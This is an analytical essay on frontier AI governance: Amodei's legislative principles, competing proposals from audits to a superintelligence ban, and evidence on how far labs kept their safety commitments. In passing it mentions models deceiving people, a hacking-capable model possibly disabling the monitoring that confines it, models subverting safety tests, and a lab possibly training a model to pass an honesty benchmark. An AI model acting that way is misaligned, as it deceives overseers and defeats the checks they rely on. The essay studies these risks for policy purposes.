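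Amodei also explained why he saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause. Models at the time could not deceive people or act on their own in any significant way, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show these behaviours, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

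The November essay turned the request into five principles for legislation, which Diario TI describes in detail. They would apply only to frontier companies:

- Risk assessment: a company assesses a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when it begins to train the model or use it internally, as well as at release. It also reports serious incidents.
- Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed third parties test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
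- Embedded evaluators: every frontier company gives outside assessors access similar to an employee's, on the pattern of banking supervision.
- A speed limit on self-improvement: for an initial 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency can extend the period.
- Pacing the frontier: regulators can block the training or deployment of a model that passes a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

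Amodei prefers the last of these to a cap on computing power, but does not propose values for the thresholds. He wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further in most areas. OpenAI, by contrast, argued in *AI progress and recommendations* against a patchwork of fifty state laws. A company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through lack of reasonable care.

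The speed limit shows most clearly why Amodei wants a law. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as writing that US frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". A company that waited 90 days alone could therefore lose most of its lead. If the law made every American developer wait, their order would stay roughly the same. Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days on its own.

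To keep Chinese developers from catching up in the meantime, Amodei also asked Congress to pass three bills that would strengthen controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The National.

Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts they are strong enough. He does not know how to write a requirement for risk reports that would be hard for xAI or Meta to satisfy only on paper, or for Anthropic if it chose to do the same. The leading companies already test their models before release, so a legal duty to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences. The power to block a model is meant to provide those consequences, but without thresholds it is hard to say when a regulator would use it.

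### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made a similar case in *Governance of superintelligence* in 2023, arguing that as costs fell and the number of developers grew, stopping would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

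The fear of authoritarian states, like the administration's argument about China, does not apply to a pause that binds every major developer. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support such a pause. If Amodei would not, he has to rely on his other two reasons.

The benefits of AI are a reason against any pause. A delay would only postpone them for society as a whole, but some patients would die waiting. Amodei recalls that his own father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Such deaths are a serious harm, but they have to be weighed against the chance of a disaster that would permanently destroy the same benefits. Whether the benefits justify the risk depends on how safely developers can build AI, and Amodei gives the least support for his view on that question.

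Amodei's principles, however, are closer to supporting a pause than his language suggests. He objects to a halt declared in advance but accepts one that results from a failed safety test. A regulator with the powers he describes could block the training of any model whose safeguards were inadequate, and if no company met the standard, frontier training would stop wherever the law applied.

Other critics object that the companies have already made the most important decision. Amodei writes that society "must have a say in how this technology is used". Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* replies that a legitimate democratic process would start by asking whether to build the technology at all, and that developers ask the public only what it would change about the product. Amodei's appeal for legislation partly answers this objection, since Congress could take up the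 question of whether to build it.

Congress has not yet acted, and the releases continue. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month as the essay, and both Anthropic and OpenAI say they mean to moderate the pace of frontier work, not stop it. The request for legislation explains why a company might refuse to hold back alone, but it doesn't show that a particular model is safe enough to release while Congress deliberates.

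### Altman, Suleyman and Hassabis

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. These limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own capabilities improve. A company would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models passed each capability threshold. If all developers shared these standards, the more cautious ones would not fall behind.

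Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. This goes further than Amodei's five principles, which would let a company keep improving its models as long as its safeguards kept up. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman leave open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

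One of those details is how to measure capability. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other evaluations. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word or word fragment that comes next at position *i*, its perplexity over *N* positions is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*). A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better.

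The measure has obvious weaknesses as a basis for shared limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore let through a model that reasons far better than it predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI also calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI would focus the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what the models do, which is closer to the danger Altman and Brockman describe.

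A year earlier, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, had rejected the idea of a race to AGI in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He proposed advanced systems with restricted autonomy for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. Suleyman would limit the kind of system a company builds, whereas Altman and Brockman would limit how capable it may become at a given time.

Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August, expressed more general support. On 1 December he reposted a statement by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who had warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself with little or no human instruction and called human control a red line. Hassabis added that human oversight and safety standards that change with the technology were essential, and that he looked forward to working with governments (凤凰网, *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI*, 2026).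 He had already called for an AI standards body in July (Deutscher, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, 2026). Kavukcuoglu, his successor, says that Google will keep people overseeing the process by which its models help to build better ones. Amodei says nobody should rely solely on promises of this kind, which companies make about their own conduct.

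## The case for binding rules or a halt

Amodei asks for a law mainly because a careful company cannot restrain a careless one. Others who want binding rules doubt that a company can reliably restrain even itself when it profits from the release it is judging. All of them agree that companies' promises cannot replace law, but their proposals range from compulsory audits to a permanent ban on the most capable systems.

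### The structural argument

The argument rests on who makes the decisions under a safety framework:

1. A developer gains money and position by releasing a powerful model early, while strangers bear much of the harm if the model proves dangerous.
2. The same developer writes the danger threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and can amend the rule.
3. Evidence about a new model is usually mixed, so many of these decisions could reasonably go either way.
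4. A developer that settles doubtful cases against itself loses ground to rivals that don't, and no outsider can overrule those rivals.
5. Developers will therefore tend to loosen, reinterpret or drop the commitments that would delay an important release.

None of this requires anyone to lie. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher blames the system rather than negligent staff. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to developers' safety policies. Her main source is Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He said the original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. His account supports the fourth premise but does not show how often such pressure changes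 a decision.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht went further in July 2024, predicting in a passage Gallagher quotes that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that a company at the frontier needs billions of dollars from investors and suppliers of computing power, who will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company founded for the sake of safety would therefore have to behave like any other business, whoever ran it.

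The prediction seemed right in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its core promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. But a company that abandons a promise can lose the trust of its staff and customers, and Hermle and Leicht give this little weight. Their account also fits poorly with Anthropic's decision in November to postpone the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights better, and Amodei said that no security incident caused the delay. Companies evidently have some room to put safety first. The structural argument requires only that this room shrinks as companies stand to lose more by being cautious.

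Competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many industry leaders think a slowdown may soon be necessary, but no company can risk slowing down alone. Suppose that two developers each have a model whose safeguards need two more months of work. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 3. If one releases and the other waits, the first gets 4 and the second gets 0. If both release, each gets 1. Each developer does better by releasing, whatever its rival does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by waiting.

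Now suppose a law sets a penalty *f* for early release, and the authorities detect a violation with probability *q*. Early release then yields 4 − *qf* if the rival waits and 1 − *qf* if it doesn't, so waiting is better in both cases once *qf* exceeds 1. Audits raise *q*, and fines or the power to block a model raise *f*, but raising either does little if the other is close to zero. Gallagher similarly complains that the maximum penalty under California's law, $1 million per violation, is trivial for a company valued at $730 billion, as OpenAI was when she wrote.

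Real developers face a less stark choice than this because they meet the same rivals repeatedly, and a reputation for care can win staff and customers. Amodei's "race to the top" is meant to change the payoffs in this way without a law. People disagree about whether reputation can outweigh the gain from going first when that gain is very large.

### The employees' letter

Some of the best evidence about competitive pressure comes from people who work under it. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatory list made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The list soon grew to 1,224, according to Mowshowitz, who reprints the letter (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

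The letter's only request is for the US government to back international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The signatories' reasons are that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The letter also contains no request for licences, audits or any other domestic law.

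Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously absent. He also quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The letter is therefore not evidence of what most employees think, although an unusual number of senior ones signed it.

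Dean Ball, the proponent of voluntary certification, now works at OpenAI and also signed the letter. He does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent not to plan for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, called the letter "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge's chance of disaster was modest or very high, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz shares much of Soares's alarm but defends the mild wording because it allowed people who agree on little besides the need to prepare to sign.

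So the letter is good evidence for the fourth premise but poor evidence for any particular remedy, because someone could sign it and consistently oppose every bill now before Congress.

### From audits to a ban

The remedies differ most in what would happen on the day of a release. Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and its tests suggest but don't prove that the model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Under self-regulation, the developer weighs the evidence and decides whether to release the model.

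Under a mandatory audit, an outsider would examine that decision. The public might learn more, but the release would still go ahead unless the law attached a consequence to a bad finding. Anthropic proposed one in a draft bill it took to Congress in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarises Politico's account, says evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Tests that only suggested a danger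 would probably not meet that standard, so Monday's release would proceed.

Under a licensing system, a developer could not release a model until an agency approved it, and unresolved doubt would count against release. Altman endorsed a licensing agency in 2023. According to the technology site Gizmodo, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt data centre construction until Congress passed several laws, including one requiring government approval of AI systems before release. A drawback of licensing is that officials who expect more blame for a disaster than for a delayed medical discovery will tend to refuse too often. Amodei's five principles fall between an audit and a licence, since regulators could block a model but would not have to approve each one.

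In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose licensing private regulators to oversee AI developers. They argue that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal aims into technical requirements quickly enough (the technical deficit), but that if industry writes the requirements, unaccountable people make choices that belong to the public (the democratic deficit). Under their proposal, the government would set the outcome it wants, license several private regulators that can show they achieve it, and require every developer to hire one. A private regulator could inspect the developer, impose requirements and collect fines, and could lose its licence if it performed badly.

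Competition should make the private regulators cheaper and more inventive without making them lax, because a developer can switch only to another regulator that meets the government's standard. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark suggest that the government set a date after which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming firm. A group of experts would license a firm only if its work justified "high confidence" that a model it had cleared would not help non-state attackers produce listed agents, even under the best known methods of attack.

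The scheme is easiest to run where accidents are frequent enough to count. A government can compare accident rates among self-driving cars under different regulators, but it can't learn much from the absence of a catastrophe. A private regulator whose methods left a 2% annual chance of disaster would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record after five years (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). To judge how well a regulator prevents catastrophes, the government would have to rely on experts' opinion of its methods. Private regulators would also still get their income from the developers they regulate. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models regulatory markets mathematically, finds that their effect on safety depends on the incentives the government gives private regulators.

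A ban would stop a sufficiently capable model regardless of its test results. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban the development or deployment of superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models, so systems short of superintelligence would end up under something close to licensing. Companies that broke the rules would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

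The bill's weak point is its definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". The difference matters because OpenAI presented Astra as the start of the "AGI era", so a prosecutor could argue that a model already on sale matches people across a broad range of tasks.

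An earlier proposal from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, was less absolute. Its October 2025 statement called for prohibiting superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement on how to build it safely and strong public support for doing so. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. Someone who believes, as Amodei does, that developers can build such systems safely could accept those conditions and try to meet them.

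### Who would judge the models, and where

Critics of regulation argue that officials don't understand frontier models well enough to judge them. Hadfield and Clark agree that this is a serious problem. Regulatory markets are one answer, since the government would keep control of the goals but leave the technical work to private regulators. The government would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad regulator.

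Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that neither regulators nor scientists can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. They say approving models one by one would therefore produce "safety-washing", with companies continuing dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". MIRI argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers' frameworks fall short of ordinary risk assessment in mature fields, even though AI systems, unlike the systems assessed in those fields, may actively subvert the test.

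If Westover and Sheffield are right, their point counts against self-regulation at least as much as against licensing, because a developer that cannot measure the danger has no sound basis for deciding to release. Their point does not justify a halt by itself, because that also requires believing that the unmeasured danger outweighs the benefits of continuing, and people who agree about the state of the science can still disagree about that.

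Even competent auditors need a demanding standard to check against. Gallagher argues that a company will pass an audit against a framework it designed to be easy. An earlier essay, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, urged developers to say plainly that their policies were voluntary commitments made in a race and that governments should not adopt them as public policy. Ball has argued that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to write a better standard, and Gallagher thinks he is probably right. She proposes giving the job to an independent expert body under government supervision, like the one that writes American accounting rules. This seems the right division of labour, although many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that the body would have to constrain.

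A strict national rule might also drive development abroad. A rule about release is hard to escape by moving, because a country can apply it to every model sold there, wherever the developer trained it. Rules about training and internal deployment are easier to escape, because a developer could train a model abroad and use it to speed up its own research without selling it. Amodei would close part of this gap by blocking chip exports to China and remote access from China to data centres, and Sanders and Casar would make an international ban the aim of American foreign policy.

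Hadfield and Clark also dispute the assumption that China will not regulate. China requires providers of generative AI services that could shape public opinion to register their algorithms and undergo a security assessment. A Chinese technical standard calls for a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Chinese developers therefore do work under rules, though much of this regulation protects the state's control over public speech and is poor evidence that China would accept limits on dangerous capabilities.

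Some supporters of regulation worry that it will come too late. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), five sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. On 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, they asked the companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development that third parties could verify. They did not mean the agreement to replace legislation. Unlike a company's own framework, it would have every developer slow down together and let outsiders check. Even this plan may need the government's help, because competitors who agree to slow down may run into antitrust law, as the OpenAI employee Geoff Penington noted when he signed the July letter.

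### What the structural argument predicts

If the argument is sound, we should expect companies to keep commitments that demand little of them, such as publishing reports and hiring evaluators, and to weaken those that would delay an important model. We should expect most of these changes when a model is approaching the relevant threshold. We should also expect developers to lean towards interpreting inconclusive tests as permitting release, especially when a rival is about to release something similar. In Washington, we should expect them to prefer laws that adopt their existing frameworks over laws that let someone else block a model.

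A developer could refute much of this case by following its own rules and holding back a finished, profitable model for months while a rival sold an equivalent one. A delay would be much weaker evidence if the developer was comfortably ahead or released the model as soon as a competitor caught up. Supporters of a ban also predict that regulators with the power to refuse a model will hardly ever do so, because they will be unable to prove it is dangerous. Supporters of licensing reject this prediction.

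## How far companies have kept their commitments

If self-regulation works, companies should keep specific promises even when doing so delays a release. Critics expect them to keep the easy promises and fall short on the others. Three groups of researchers have scored the companies, but the scores mostly reflect what companies publish. Individual releases give better evidence because one can compare the wording of a rule with what the company did and how it explained its actions.

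### Scores for disclosure

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments on the team's 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for each indicator that its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed it had met. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each got 67%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%.

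Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% according to the paper's summary and 22.9% according to its results section. The figures differ because the researchers gave Palantir no points in the first and full marks in the second, but either one is the lowest of the eight averages. Companies did best on marking AI-made sound and images, with an average of 92%. Companies that make neither raised that average because they passed automatically, and the other eight averaged 84%.

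These figures measure what companies disclose rather than what they do. Wang and colleagues left out press reports, leaks and outside analysis, so a company caught breaking a promise would lose no points if its own documents met the scoring criteria. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption prevents the detection of child abuse on its platforms. A company could also raise its score by publishing a page about security measures it already had.

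The scoring also involved a good deal of judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the combinations, compared with about half if they had guessed at random. OpenAI and Anthropic differ by a single indicator, which means little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large to come from doubtful cases alone.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for reporting safety evaluations. A list of capabilities also serves as advertising, so companies have reason to publish it whether or not they have promised to.

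The *International AI Safety Report 2025* also finds that companies have kept their voluntary commitments inconsistently, but it almost certainly relies on this same study, so it should not count as separate evidence.

### Scores for the promises themselves

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examines what companies' safety frameworks commit them to. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores on each criterion could range from 0%, if the framework did not mention the matter, to 100%. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher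 than a statement that it "may consider" it.

Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and the lowest score was Cohere's 8%. The scores are low partly because of the benchmark used, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had already adopted on each criterion.

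The study helps explain why it is hard to establish whether companies have kept their commitments, though it does not show whether any did. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If a company has never stated a limit on risk, nobody can show that it exceeded one. Most frameworks also let the company decide whether to pause, and do not make clear who makes the final decision.

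Stelling and colleagues acknowledge limits in their method, which credits a framework for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful. They assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The ranking depends on their choice to assess only frameworks. Another project, AI Lab Watch, which also counts research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

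### Grades for safety in general

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to assessing conduct. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, and gave it to seven outside experts. Besides the companies' own documents, the evidence included press reports and a survey that five companies answered. The experts graded the companies area by area, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades.

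Anthropic received the top grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. No company got higher than a D+ for its planning for the loss of control over very advanced AI.

These grades come from an advocacy organisation. A company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute, because one of the 37 indicators is whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement against superintelligence. Another is whether it answered the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the experts share the institute's concerns. Mistral, the French developer that came last, objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights.

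The findings behind the letter grades are informative even if one discounts the grades for these reasons. The experts noted that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship model under review. OpenAI disclosed that external testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The experts also thought that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier pledges to pause. But the institute could not verify what companies reported about themselves and had to assume it was true.

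| Company | Wang and colleagues: evidence published by end of 2024 | Stelling and colleagues: content of the framework | Future of Life Institute: overall grade, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F |

The companies rank in a similar order in all three columns, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. All three studies depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so companies that write more about safety will tend to do well on all of them. The institute also used SaferAI's indicators to assess safety frameworks.

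### Late disclosure

The companies that signed the White House commitments promised to publish reports on significant new models. Google has twice faced complaints that it published a safety report only after releasing the model. When a developer does this, people can use the model before they can read about its dangers.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published the first model card about three weeks later. It said that the March version was experimental and that it would publish a card with the general release. In an open letter in August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it had honoured them and that the model had gone through safety checks.

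Google did publish the model card, but late. Its explanation, that the report could wait while the model was labelled "experimental", is unconvincing because it would let a company release a model to millions of people and decide for itself when the duty to report begins.

The second complaint concerns Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini uses more computation on a hard question. The main source is Gallagher, whose organisation, the Midas Project, campaigns on these issues and questioned Google directly. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

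Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model therefore still applied. When asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations, and said these confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, and that Google had pointed users to the evaluation of the older model during that week.

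Her inference is plausible but unproven. The comparison of scores also overstates the change in the underlying model, because Deep Think would beat the ordinary version of the same model just by computing for longer. Even so, it is hard to deny that a rise of more than 50 percentage points is a material increase in performance. If Google's second answer is true, it did the evaluations its framework required but was a week late in publishing anything about them. If it relied only on the old evaluations, it broke its own rule. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, because Google did not publish the additional evaluations when it released the update.

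### Narrow readings of a rule

A company can keep a promise to test a model before release while doing very little testing. Before it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI had made that promise to the White House and in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Two months after the launch, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date. One person told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

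OpenAI appears to have met the literal terms of its commitment, since nobody showed that it had skipped a test it had promised to run, and its rules did not say how long testing should take. But the purpose of testing before release is to act on bad results, and a company that fixes the launch date first leaves itself little room to do so. OpenAI was also late to disclose its results, publishing the system card in August, nearly three months after the launch.

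The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is better documented, since OpenAI's own publications contain both the rule and most of the facts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards each danger threshold requires. When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, these include safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", because a model good at hacking might be able to disable the systems OpenAI uses to monitor and confine it.

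OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of the model. The monitoring worked only after the fact, and OpenAI conceded that it would not be adequate for the formal report its framework requires on such safeguards. But OpenAI also stated that no such safeguards were necessary. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the framework was meant to require them only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

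The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the model had gone through the full testing process. According to the spokesperson, substitute tests had found no long-range autonomy, and experts inside the company, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, read the documents and found them unambiguous. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion.

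The framework's text mostly supports the critics. Its description of the risk includes the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the list of required safeguards next to it has no such condition. OpenAI can reasonably answer that a safeguard should be read together with the risk it is meant to address.

Another part of the framework makes it harder to accept OpenAI's reading that the cybersecurity rule covers only models with long-range autonomy. In that part, OpenAI deals with long-range autonomy separately and proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for models rated High in any category. If that proposal already covers every highly capable model with long-range autonomy, the cybersecurity rule adds little unless it also applies to models without such autonomy.

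Still, the doubt about whether a High cyber rating requires misalignment safeguards predates this release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong commentary on the 2025 version, lists these safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating but adds the word "probably".

Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it admitted that it had no robust test for this. The published evidence is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it. OpenAI also had no evidence that the model was inclined to sabotage the company's work or escape its control.

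OpenAI treated two similar doubts about the model differently. It had no definitive proof that the model was High in cybersecurity, but applied that rating because it could not rule it out. It also lacked a reliable test for autonomy, but concluded from substitute tests and its own experts' judgment that the model fell short of High. OpenAI had already built the safeguards that a High rating in cybersecurity required, but said that those required for autonomy were not ready.

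The framework accepts a model's inability to act autonomously as an argument for safety from a misaligned model. OpenAI could have made that argument in a formal safeguards report before using the model widely, or amended the rule first. Instead it announced its interpretation of the rule in the document that accompanied the release. That interpretation was narrow at best, and on the more natural reading of the text, OpenAI breached the framework. A similar dispute arose in July 2026, when Calvin told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally appeared to have reached Critical.

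### Plain breaches

xAI committed the clearest breach among the five main developers. According to Gallagher, xAI said in the framework it published in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark, which tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise presents as true. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

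xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding. There is something to this, since a test of honesty in conversation may reveal little about how well a programming tool works. Gallagher answers that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with a model that acts on a user's behalf than with one that only talks. But the timing is enough to dispose of xAI's defence. The company had published the rule a week earlier, when it must have known that a coding model was about to come out, and nothing in Gallagher's account suggests that it wrote in an exception. It could still point out that its framework describes procedures it "may utilize", but then the limit was never a commitment at all.

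xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. This may mean that the company had begun to take its rule seriously, or that it had trained the model to pass. It also shows how little the rule demands, because a model that lies in almost half of the test cases can meet it.

Stelling and colleagues add that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised to share evaluation results. xAI's failure is so easy to prove partly because its numerical limits are more definite than most companies'. If critics punish only breaches they can prove, every company has a reason to write vaguer rules.

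Several companies, mostly smaller ones, also broke the Seoul commitments. Signatories had to publish a safety framework by the summit in France in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so well before then. xAI had only a draft by the deadline, made up largely of placeholders, and took another six months to replace it. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework at Mistral or Zhipu, now called Z.ai. These breaches are clear because the promise had a deadline and anyone could check whether the document existed.

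### Promises kept

By the same test, most of the Seoul signatories kept their promise. Twelve companies, none of which had a framework before 2023, published one even though no general law required it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also kept most of their promises about testing and reporting, as far as the record shows. Of the companies in Wang and colleagues' study, only these two got full marks for red-teaming, and only they had agreements that let the US government examine their models directly. Anthropic has a public page listing its commitments and what it has done about each. This makes gaps easier for critics to find, and Wang and colleagues recommend the practice to other companies.

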